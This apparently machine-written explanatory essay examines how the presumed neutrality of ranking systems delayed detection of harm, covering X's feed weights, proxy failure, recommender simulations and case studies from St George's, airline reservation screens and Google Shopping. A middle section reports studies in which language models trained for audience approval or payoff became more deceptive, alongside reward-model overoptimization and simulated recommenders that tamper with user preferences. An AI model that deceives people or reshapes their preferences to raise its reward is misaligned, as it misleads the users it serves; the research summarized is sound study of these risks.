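# How the presumed neutrality of algorithms delayed the detection of harmful optimization

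## What ranking systems optimize, and what it means to call them neutral

A ranking system is software that orders items or people by giving each one a score. Search engines, social media feeds, video recommendations, online advertisement delivery, and programs that sort job applicants, university candidates or hospital patients all work this way. Amazon launched the first large online recommender in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted the technique in the 2010s. Researchers have since found search engines that returned sexualised pages for the query "Black girls", hiring software that marked down qualified women, and policing software that overestimated crime in communities of colour. Such harms have sometimes continued for years before anyone outside the responsible organisation could demonstrate them.

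One explanation for the delay is the presumption of neutrality, which is the belief, held before any test, that an automated system favours no group, content or interest. A formula seems impartial, so people don't check it. Competing explanations are that companies keep their systems secret, outsiders lack data, the systems make money, and some of the harms are hard to measure even for someone looking for them. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of what a ranking system does and what people mean when they call one neutral.

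### From candidates to a feed

The feed on X, formerly Twitter, makes a convenient specimen because the company has published much of its code. In the documentation to its May release, X (2026) describes a retrieval step that gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. For each candidate, a model then predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it, mute its author, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

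Score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The ranking system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. X released a fuller version of the code in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's blog post about the code, reports that each request involves a few thousand candidate posts, about sixty predictions for each, and a finished feed of 35 posts. In that release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. The table applies these weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

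| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Score | | 0.097 | 0.213 |

Post B wins easily, but only because of the replies. The user is less likely to like it than Post A and twice as likely to report it. If the reply weight drops from 5 to 0.5, Post A wins by 0.052 to 0.033; the order flips at a weight of about 1.1. Users' behaviour doesn't determine whether the weight should be above or below 1.1, so somebody has to choose.

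X's documentation states that the company has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That claim describes the predictions, but the weights that turn them into an order are constants in a configuration file, and X keeps changing them. Mick, a user who follows the releases, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the like weight was 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had changed four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. Other rules adjust the score after the weighted predictions are added up. In the August code, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow kept only 75% of their score, and an author's second post in the same feed kept 62.5%.

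In the final step, users respond to what they see, and their responses become the data for the model's next predictions. But users can only respond to posts they are shown, and they pay more attention to those near the top of the list. If the system wrongly ranks a post low, it therefore collects little evidence of the mistake. Designers know this and usually reserve some room for exploration. For example, X's August code could lift one post from a little-known author to around the fifteenth slot.

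### What the score stands in for

A ranking system's objective is the number its builders set it to raise. A company may want revenue, or contented users who come back next year, but neither goal is specific enough to determine which post to show one person at a given moment. Engagement can guide that choice because users immediately respond to each post or don't. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason almost every social media recommender ranks mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is therefore a proxy, an objective that stands in for something harder to measure.

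The proxies that ranking systems optimize can diverge from what they are meant to measure. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time after sexualized and misleading thumbnails had spread across the site. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Companies still have a commercial incentive to optimize proxies because, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, session length, engagement and return visits measure the attention that companies sell to advertisers.

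Harmful optimization is harm that a system causes by succeeding at its objective. This makes it harder to detect than a malfunction. A server crash sets off alarms, but when a feed does harm by raising engagement, the dashboard engineers use to track engagement shows an improvement.

Often the harm takes the form of an emergent strategy, a pattern of behaviour that nobody specified and that arises because it raises the objective. Advertisements showing earwax and toenail fungus are an example. According to the Knight essay on recommenders, they almost certainly came from the optimization of click-through rates, which advertisers then learned to exploit, rather than from a malicious advertiser or a psychologist. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so the system records a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity. It doesn't count the people who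 recoil and leave the page.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

When companies, critics and courts argue about whether a system is neutral, they can mean at least four things.

- The system uses no group variable. Some years ago Netflix users complained that the site seemed to match film thumbnails to their race, so that Black users saw two minor Black characters advertising a film. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for race.
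- The system applies one rule to everyone. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that Google delivers search results "in a neutral way", by assessing relevance to a keyword.
- Nobody intended a bias. In 2016, when a neo-Nazi page topped the results for "did the Holocaust happen?", Google answered that the presence of hate sites did not mean it endorsed them.
- The outcomes are even: different groups see the same opportunities, or suffer the same rate of errors.

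Netflix's reply was accurate but beside the point. Viewing history correlates with race, so a system that personalizes by it can reconstruct something close to race even if no one designed it to.

A ranking system can be neutral in the sense that it uses no data on gender and still produce very different results for men and women. Suppose a website has 1,000 users, 500 men and 500 women, and can show an apprenticeship notice to 300 of them. It has no data on gender and ranks users by their predicted probability of clicking. Its only useful predictor is whether they have watched repair videos. The predicted probability is 6% for those who have and 4% for those who haven't. If 240 of the men and 60 of the women have watched them, these 300 people rank highest, so 48% of the men and 12% of the women see the notice.

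The system used no group variable and applied one rule to everyone, and nobody meant any harm, yet men are four times as likely as women to see the job notice. Men are only slightly more interested in the job, with an average predicted click rate of about 5.0% against 4.2% for women. But the system shows the notice only to people who score above a cut-off, so a small difference in scores can determine whether someone sees it. Ranking produces only slightly more expected clicks than a lottery would, 18 compared with about 14. When the operator retrains the system, about 14 of those 18 new clicks will have come from men, and the 440 women who never saw the notice will contribute no data.

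In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias, a step that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats as founding the field. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, which here include whatever drew more men than women to repair videos. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, such as having a single crude clue and 300 places. Emergent bias arises in the context of use, as when retraining on a skewed audience deepens the skew. It is broader than emergent strategy, since a system can become biased just because a new population starts using it, even if this doesn't increase any objective. Emergent bias is also the kind most likely to escape a check before launch, because the conditions that produce it don't exist yet.

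### Whether a ranking could be neutral

Milo Phillips-Brown, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks most systems are not neutral. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2024) defines a system as neutral only if values external to its aim play no role in how it delivers results. A search engine that aims at relevance is neutral if it orders pages by relevance alone.

Relevance has several dimensions. For example, two pages might both answer the query "hurricane". One explains in detail how hurricanes form, but also covers forest fires and an obscure storm. The other explains hurricanes briefly and covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first is more relevant by subject matter, while the second is more relevant by popularity and similarity of topic. To rank them, the engine has to weight these dimensions, and the aim of relevance doesn't determine the weights. They have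 to come from something else, such as cost, habit or a view about what the public ought to know. A value other than relevance therefore plays a role, and the engine is not neutral. X faces the same problem when it sets a numerical weight for replies.

Phillips-Brown grants that the searcher's own purpose can sometimes supply the weighting, but a child who types "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no purpose precise enough to do so. Choosing at random does not help either. Suppose that a newspaper will interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. Drawing from all six gives each candidate an equal chance, but makes the interview twice as likely to go to a Republican. Tossing a coin to choose the party, then drawing one of its candidates, gives the parties an equal chance, but gives each Democrat twice the chance of each Republican. The fourth meaning of neutrality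 has the same problem, because outcomes can only be even between some particular set of groups.

The argument works only if things that differ along several dimensions are sometimes incomparable overall, which some philosophers dispute. But even a critic who believes that one weighting is uniquely correct would have to show that a real company had found it, which seems difficult.

Phillips-Brown argues that complaints of bias can make sense even if every ranking involves outside values, because those values can play two roles. They *complement* the ranking's aim when they settle what it leaves open. This is unavoidable, so the sensible complaint is about which values are used. They *override* the aim when they push a less relevant page above a more relevant one. This is avoidable, and the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for doing it to favour its own shopping service.

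The more troubling consequence for detecting harm is that a system can pursue an aim neutrally whether or not the aim is a good one. A page denying the Holocaust is relevant to the question of whether the Holocaust happened, so on this account the neo-Nazi result of 2016 was correct for an engine that aimed purely at relevance, and demoting the page for being false introduced an outside value. A feed that ranks purely by engagement can likewise be neutral in this sense and still do constant damage. An operator can therefore sincerely report that nothing interferes with how the system pursues its objective without addressing the system's effects.

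### Dating a harm, and ways of finding one

Judging whether a belief delayed detection requires dates. Very different cases can be compared using four: when the harm began, when insiders first noticed it, when outsiders first had evidence of it, and when the operator changed the system. The first three dates give two detection lags, one for insiders and one for outsiders.

Internal lag = date insiders first notice − date the harm begins

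Public lag = date outsiders first have evidence − date the harm begins

Suppose the apprenticeship website starts ranking in January 2020, an employee spots the skew in June 2020, outside researchers publish evidence in January 2023, and the company changes the system in June 2023. The internal lag is five months and the public lag is three years. For 31 months the company knew about the skew and the public did not, and a belief in neutrality within the company cannot explain that gap. The five months from publication to repair are a delay in acting rather than in noticing. In real cases, the start of a harm is often a guess, the "insiders" may be one analyst whom nobody heeded, and outsiders sometimes notice first.

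What outsiders can find out about a system depends on the methods they use. An audit is a planned test of a system's outputs by people inside or outside the organisation that runs it, though the word also covers inspections of code. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) surveys most of the main types of audit.

- In code inspection, auditors read the program itself, which can reveal the objective but seldom the effects.
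- In scraping, auditors collect a platform's pages automatically and count what appears on them.
- With simulated accounts, software behaves like a user of a chosen kind and records what the platform shows it.
- With volunteers' data, real users pass on what they see, often through a browser extension.
- With paired ads, auditors buy two advertisements with the same audience and budget, so that a difference in who sees them comes from the platform.

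*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public systems and found that code inspection was underexplored. Limited access to code partly explains this, but access alone does not settle much. Researchers told Engadget, in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the code X released early that year lacked the transparency they needed. The August release added the weights, but readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside X could confirm it was running the published code. Even a complete and honest copy of the apprenticeship website's program would not mention men or women, since the skew appears only when people use the site.

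Presumed neutrality is one of several possible causes of the delays, and each would leave different evidence. If the cause was secrecy and lack of access, insiders should have found the harm quickly and the public much later. If it was commercial incentive, insiders should have known about the harm but not repaired it until outsiders forced them to. If the harm was hard to measure, some people should have looked hard for years and found nothing. If the cause was presumed neutrality, the data should have been at hand and a simple comparison would have exposed the harm, but nobody made it because nobody thought there was anything to compare.

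## Theory and simulation: how harmful strategies arise without intent

Harmful strategies can arise even when an algorithm is neutral in the sense people often mean, that nobody designed it to do harm. Theory and simulation describe two ways this happens. A system can optimize a proxy so hard that the proxy stops tracking the intended goal. A system that is rewarded over a long period can also earn more reward by making its users easier to please.

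### When a proxy parts from its goal

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that proxies differ from their goals partly because people have to build them with limited time and resources, and can't include long-term outcomes that nobody has observed yet. The mismatch may do little harm as long as the system relies only lightly on the proxy.

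Suppose a site has 1,000 videos. For 990 of them, the number of minutes people watch equals the video's value to them, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other ten are bait, which people watch for 12 minutes and regret, so their value is −5. The site ranks the videos by watch time and shows only the top of the list.

| Videos shown | Average watch time | Average value |
|---|---|---|
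| All 1,000 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Top 500 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Top 100 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| Top 20 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| Top 10 | 12.0 | −5.0 |

Selecting more strictly for watch time helps at first, because most videos with a high watch time are good. As selection tightens further, bait takes up more of the list and the list's value collapses. Watch time keeps rising throughout, so the decline can't be detected from it.

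This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. The strong form occurs when extreme errors in the measure are common enough relative to extreme values of the real goal.

Researchers have measured the effect in language models, which developers often train to please a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" model in place of human judgment, so that the proxy score could be compared with a true one. The true score rose as training moved the model away from its starting point, then stalled or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for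 reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of training depends on the data behind the proxy:

Gain in true score ≈ constant × √min(K, log M)

K measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, more training brings no further gain and risks a loss. More data raises the maximum gain very slowly. Doubling it requires increasing M from a thousand to about a trillion.

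A proxy that worked well in a weak system may fail in a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this. In its model, maximizing a simple proxy produces an outcome far worse than the status quo if the system is sufficiently capable, but can improve on the status quo if the system's capabilities are limited enough.

The same problem can affect a platform with good intentions. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants its users to be happy but observes only their engagement. Because people often choose in the moment what they don't want on reflection, some changes raise engagement but make users less happy, and engagement can climb steadily until users abruptly quit.

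### Training language models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when the proxy is an audience's approval. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

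Nothing in the training rewarded false claims, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. Another language model compared new messages with their source material and flagged harmful ones. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain | Harmful before | Harmful after |
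|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone, and one post about a bombing changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

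The best-known figure from the study, 188.6% more disinformation, is Qwen's result on social media. Some of the other percentages reflect small absolute changes. Each test covered 1,024 items, so Qwen's 40% rise in sales misrepresentation means about 13 misleading pitches instead of nine. The rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is more substantial. The abstract pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs, and the first is a gain in win rate rather than in sales.

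The persuasion worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The harms were less robust. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by demographics instead of biographies, populist rhetoric and sales misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. The simulated audience also couldn't check claims, whereas real customers can find out that a case isn't silicone and punish the seller.

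Later experiments found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training bargaining agents to maximize their own payoff made them more deceptive, again without any reward for deception. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes work by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

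### Gaining by changing the user

The audience in *Moloch's Bargain* keeps the same tastes throughout, but a feed that someone sees every day can also change what that person likes.

Suppose a feed shows a user one item per round for ten rounds. The user clicks item A with probability 0.5 each time it appears. The user clicks item B with probability 0.40 the first time, and each showing raises that probability by 0.05, up to 0.80.

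Always A: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks

Always B: 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.80 = 6.2 expected clicks

A short-sighted system compares A's 0.50 with B's 0.40 and shows A in every round, so B never gets the showings that would raise its appeal. A system that maximizes clicks over all ten rounds shows B from the start, and the calculation is the same whether B is jazz or a conspiracy theory. This system gets fewer clicks at first, catches up after five rounds and then pulls ahead, because showing B shifts the user's taste. Judged by the user's original taste, ten showings of B are worth only 4.0 clicks, compared with 5.0 for A.

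*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that keeping systems short-sighted can fail to prevent this. In the paper's game, a selfish move gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its current score should always be selfish, and with ordinary training the learners almost always were. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round had better conditions when selection came, so their copies spread. In large populations cooperation became common, although each learner was still trained only on the current round.

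Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same process can favour learners that change their users. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article raised interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. With selection, the recommenders became accurate faster, and users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, the result shows that selection can speed them up but doesn't measure how common they are.

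A company can unintentionally select in a similar way by trying several short-sighted rankers and keeping the one with the best figures at the end of the trial. In the ten-round example, a four-round trial would favour a ranker that shows A, while a ten-round trial would favour one that shows B.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system with a long horizon. It recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward when the user clicked. Drawing loosely on research into polarization, they assumed that partisans who see articles from the other side become more likely to click on articles from their own. The system had no data on anyone's opinions, only counts of what it had recommended and what the user had clicked.

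The system spent roughly the first quarter of a left-wing user's session testing left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which such users rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user was by then more likely to click than at the start. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right reversed. It couldn't polarize centrists, so it showed them what they liked. An audit comparing left-wing with right-wing users would have found roughly equal treatment.

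Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a system as exploiting it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned had recommendations not affected users' tastes. Repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy, even though a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then mostly stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards. An operator therefore can't rule out tampering just because it offers little extra reward.

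*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-horizon systems. The simulated users' tastes could drift, and users with certain tastes were more predictable, so a system could gain engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The long-horizon system scored 7.49 on engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. Judged by users' initial tastes, however, the long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99.

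The short-sighted system also shifted tastes, though less strongly. The ten-round example suggests one way this can happen. If a short-sighted system shows B three times while exploring, the probability of a click rises to 0.55, and the system favors B from then on.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-horizon system that earned extra reward for choices suited to users' original tastes and to the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Its score measured by original tastes rose to 6.21, but engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, though few companies would accept it voluntarily.

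CITRIS, a University of California research centre, said the study revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", but the study simulated both the systems and the users. Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which the incentive to manipulate would be visible, and wrote that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

### Whether deployed systems look far enough ahead

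The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a much stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible*, arguing that social media algorithms already make users more predictable by changing their preferences, with political extremism among the results. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubts that existing ones did. It argues that changing people's preferences is hard, and that any gain from doing so might be indistinguishable from noise or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

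The way companies build recommenders gives this doubt some support. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional recommenders as "greedy one-step models", which pick the item with the highest predicted immediate response. It calls the use of reinforcement learning, the usual method for optimizing over many steps, "scarce" in web-scale recommenders.

But the same researchers, who work at Pinterest, were trying to change that. Their system maximizes the total of a weighted score much like X's over a whole session instead of one item at a time. In a live test on a video platform, it raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a system trained on the long-run value of ties between users and authors raised weekly retention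 by 0.021% in a test on 20% of users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest used predictions of whether people would return to a saved post, including within a week, and tested the change for two months with about 12 million users in each group.

These horizons run from one session to a few weeks, which is long enough for the ten-round example but much shorter than the years over which a person's politics might change. The reported results cover viewing, revenue and return visits, not changes in people's tastes. The objection also doesn't apply to proxy failure, which doesn't require a long horizon. *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, rewarded the models for one message at a time.

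Another objection is that real users can resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who gradually cut their use of a platform and finds that their opinions return to where they began. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that users are protected in the same way, though they also see less content. This is a limitation of models with passive users, but cutting back only helps people who notice the drift or who happen to do it for other reasons.

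The simulations show that ordinary training can produce strategies that tamper with users, and that engagement figures won't reveal them. They can't show whether a deployed recommender has learned such a strategy, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users change. A better test would compare how people's tastes change over long exposure to the recommender with how the tastes of similar people change under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues' method estimates that difference from records of what users saw and chose. Applying Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition would require retraining the system on users whose tastes stay fixed. Both approaches need logs or software that usually only the operator has.

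## Investigations using institutions' own records: admissions, airline screens, shopping search and patient ranking

In four well-documented cases, insiders, regulators or researchers obtained records that operators normally keep private. A London medical school screened out women and applicants with foreign-sounding names. American airlines put their own flights at the top of travel agents' screens. Google gave its shopping service a position that rival services couldn't get. A health-risk score used across the United States ranked Black patients below white patients who were no sicker.

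The biases had different origins. The airlines designed theirs, and Google designed at least part of its own. The medical school copied its bias from its staff's past decisions, and the health score became biased by predicting a proxy. Only the health score's bias is emergent in the strict sense, because nobody specified it. A bias produced by a proxy can be harder to detect than a designed one because even the people who built the system may not know about it.

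### St George's: a program that imitated its predecessors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but also hoped to make the process fairer by removing inconsistencies between assessors. The sift was the most important stage because it eliminated about three-quarters of applicants on paper, while about 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer.

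Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until the results matched. In 1979 the computer and the assessors graded the same applicants, and the match was 90–95%. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, calls this figure a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum calls it a rate of agreement. The school's administrators took it as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

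That test could not have exposed discrimination, because it measured how closely the program matched the assessors' grades. A program without the assessors' prejudices would have matched those grades less closely and looked worse.

The application form didn't ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, later saw how the score changed when an administrator altered these details for one applicant. Lower scores were better. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the applicant scored 19 as a white man, enough for an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. IEEE Spectrum reports penalties of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman, which add up to the 18-point difference.

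Several people had a chance to stop this earlier. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and, by Collier's account, saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who worked with the program, warned his manager that it discriminated. According to a confidential memo, the manager told him to keep quiet, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Collier was known for his work on discrimination. He eventually became suspicious of a handwritten number on the application forms and wrote four letters to the dean, who told him in a corridor that he wouldn't understand the program.

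In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open door while Evans was processing applications, and asked him to change an applicant's sex and race. Franglen then came in, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse." The next day Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law.

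IEEE Spectrum gives a different account, in which staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants reviewed the program and noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Collier and Burke then heard about the review. Collier was there, though he wrote his account 34 years later. In both versions, people at the school had enough information to act before the two lecturers went to the Commission.

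The Commission reported in February 1988 that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the Commission criticised the staff because many didn't know what the program contained and those who did failed to report the bias. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports the school's defence that it didn't know the program had a racial element and that nobody had raised the point in reviews. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

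The discrimination has no clear starting date because the assessors were already practising it. The program took over all the screening in 1982. An insider had objected within two years, outsiders had evidence after four, and the operator stopped using the program after about six.

#### How a diverse intake hid the bias

St George's looked better than most of its neighbours in a survey by Burke and Collier, who counted names among students who sat their final examinations from 1982 to 1984. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Most of the students surveyed would have entered medical school in the late 1970s, before the program was doing all the screening, so the survey could reveal little about the program's effects.

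A more basic problem was that the application form did not record race, so nobody knew what share of applicants were non-European. A student body that is 12% non-European could be evidence of generosity if 5% of applicants were non-European, or of discrimination if 25% were. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about race to help protect minority applicants. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990, later found that ethnic minorities made up 26.3% of applicants nationally.

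Many of the rejected applicants later got in through clearing, the process British universities use to fill spare places after exam results come out. Younge reports that 37% of non-Caucasian entrants to St George's came this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. If 18 of 150 entrants (12%) were non-Caucasian, these rates would mean that non-Caucasians made up about 31% of students who entered through clearing but only 9% of those who entered by the ordinary route. The overall 12% would hide both the harm done by the program and the extent to which good exam results later offset it.

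Staff's belief that the program was fair plausibly explains why the committee approved it and why so many of them never asked how it worked. IEEE Spectrum says many regarded the machine as unquestionable. But that belief can't explain the delay after 1984, when a manager heard that the program discriminated and chose to keep that quiet.

The program may even have made the discrimination easier to prove. The assessors' prejudice had been spread across thousands of judgments, whereas the program expressed it as a number of points that Collier could check by changing two answers. Medical schools went on discriminating without such a program. In the study of 1990 applicants, those from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get in, even after the researchers accounted for qualifications and some other predictors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did,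 which suggests that selectors were reacting to names.

### Airline screens: an advantage that the owners defended

In the airline case, the insiders already knew what their systems were doing. American Airlines had run a computerized reservation system called Sabre since the early 1960s. In 1976 it began installing terminals in travel agencies, and about 130 agency offices had the system by the end of that year, according to Sabre's company history. United Airlines built a competing system, Apollo. By the time the Seventh Circuit appeals court ruled on the regulation of these systems in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), agencies using American's system accounted for 43% of travel agency revenue, and those using United's accounted for 27%. Airlines sold 57% of their tickets, measured by revenue, through such systems.

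Each system also listed competitors' flights, because agents would have had little use for a system that left them out. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and agents had to press a button to see more, so the owner could gain business just by changing the order.

The Seventh Circuit gives a hypothetical example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a penalty of 30 minutes to competitors' flights before sorting them:

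Frontier: 12:00 + 30 minutes = 12:30

United: 12:25 + 0 minutes = 12:25

United's flight appears first. The screen still shows the true departure times, so an alert agent can spot the trick, but many customers don't care about 25 minutes. With enough competing flights, the penalty can push a more convenient flight off the first screen.

An owner could also favour itself more subtly. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how employees at American Airlines learned that travel agents tended to choose the first flight listed, even when it wasn't the best one. The employees, who called their work on the display "screen science", could choose sorting criteria that matched distinctive features of American's own flights, such as their connecting points or nonstop services. Such a display is neutral in one common sense, because it applies the same criteria to every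 airline, but someone chose those criteria to favour one airline.

*Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a 1983 analysis done for United. The analysis estimated that equipping a travel agency with United's Apollo system instead of another airline's raised United's revenue by 13%. United objected that this figure included sales it had merely avoided losing to a rival's system, but it still estimated its extra profits from 1978 to 1984 at more than $40 million. GAO found the evidence too weak to determine the size of the gain.

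Travel agents and competing airlines noticed that the first flight listed was often American's, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Their complaints led Congress to ask for an investigation, which the Justice Department and the industry's regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, began in 1982. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display and the extra market share it brought were the competitive reason for building the system.

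The Board proposed rules in March 1984, adopted them in July, and put them into effect in November. They banned biased displays, except against certain foreign airlines. Few ranking systems have faced a disclosure rule as strict as the one they imposed. According to Sandvig and colleagues, anyone could ask a system's owner for the criteria it used to order flights and the weight of each one.

The bias may have begun in about 1978, when United's estimate of its extra profits starts. If so, the official investigation came about four years later and the rules about six years later. Agents presumably noticed odd results before they complained to Congress. Presumed neutrality explains little of the delay, at least among agents and competitors. Passengers were less able to notice the bias because they didn't see the screen.

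Rival airlines soon alleged that the displays were still biased despite the rules. A Federal Register notice (1997) discussed complaints that Apollo's owner had changed how the system displayed single-plane flights in a way that benefited United and its other main owners. The government let the rules lapse in 2004, mainly because US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, although a system that no airline owned could still sell an airline the top places in its display. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) kept the ban on biased displays for another six months to give the industry time to prepare.

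### Foundem and Google Shopping: knowing about a demotion without knowing its cause

Unlike American Airlines, Google told the public that it did not favour its own interests. It wrote in its list of company principles that it never manipulated rankings to put its partners higher.

Adam and Shivaun Raff launched Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in June 2006. Within days its pages had fallen far down Google's results, although other search engines still ranked them well. The Raffs told the BBC in 2024 that they at first assumed a spam filter had caught the site by mistake, and that Google would correct the error once they reached the right person. Their belief that the system was basically fair influenced how they explained the demotion, but did not stop them from noticing it.

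Foundem complained to the European Commission in November 2009, and Google lifted the demotion the next month. Google said publicly that it designed its algorithms to rank results by how useful people would find them, and that it had nothing against specialised search sites.

Other evidence that Google favoured its own services was already available. In 2007 Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, told a conference that the company put its own finance and map links first as a matter of policy. Sandvig and colleagues report that in 2010 the economist Benjamin Edelman found apparently hard-coded rules that put Google's own services at the top for some searches. Google Health always came first for the health terms he tried. Adding a comma to the end of a search term could make the favoured link disappear, which is hard to explain if the system was ranking by relevance alone.

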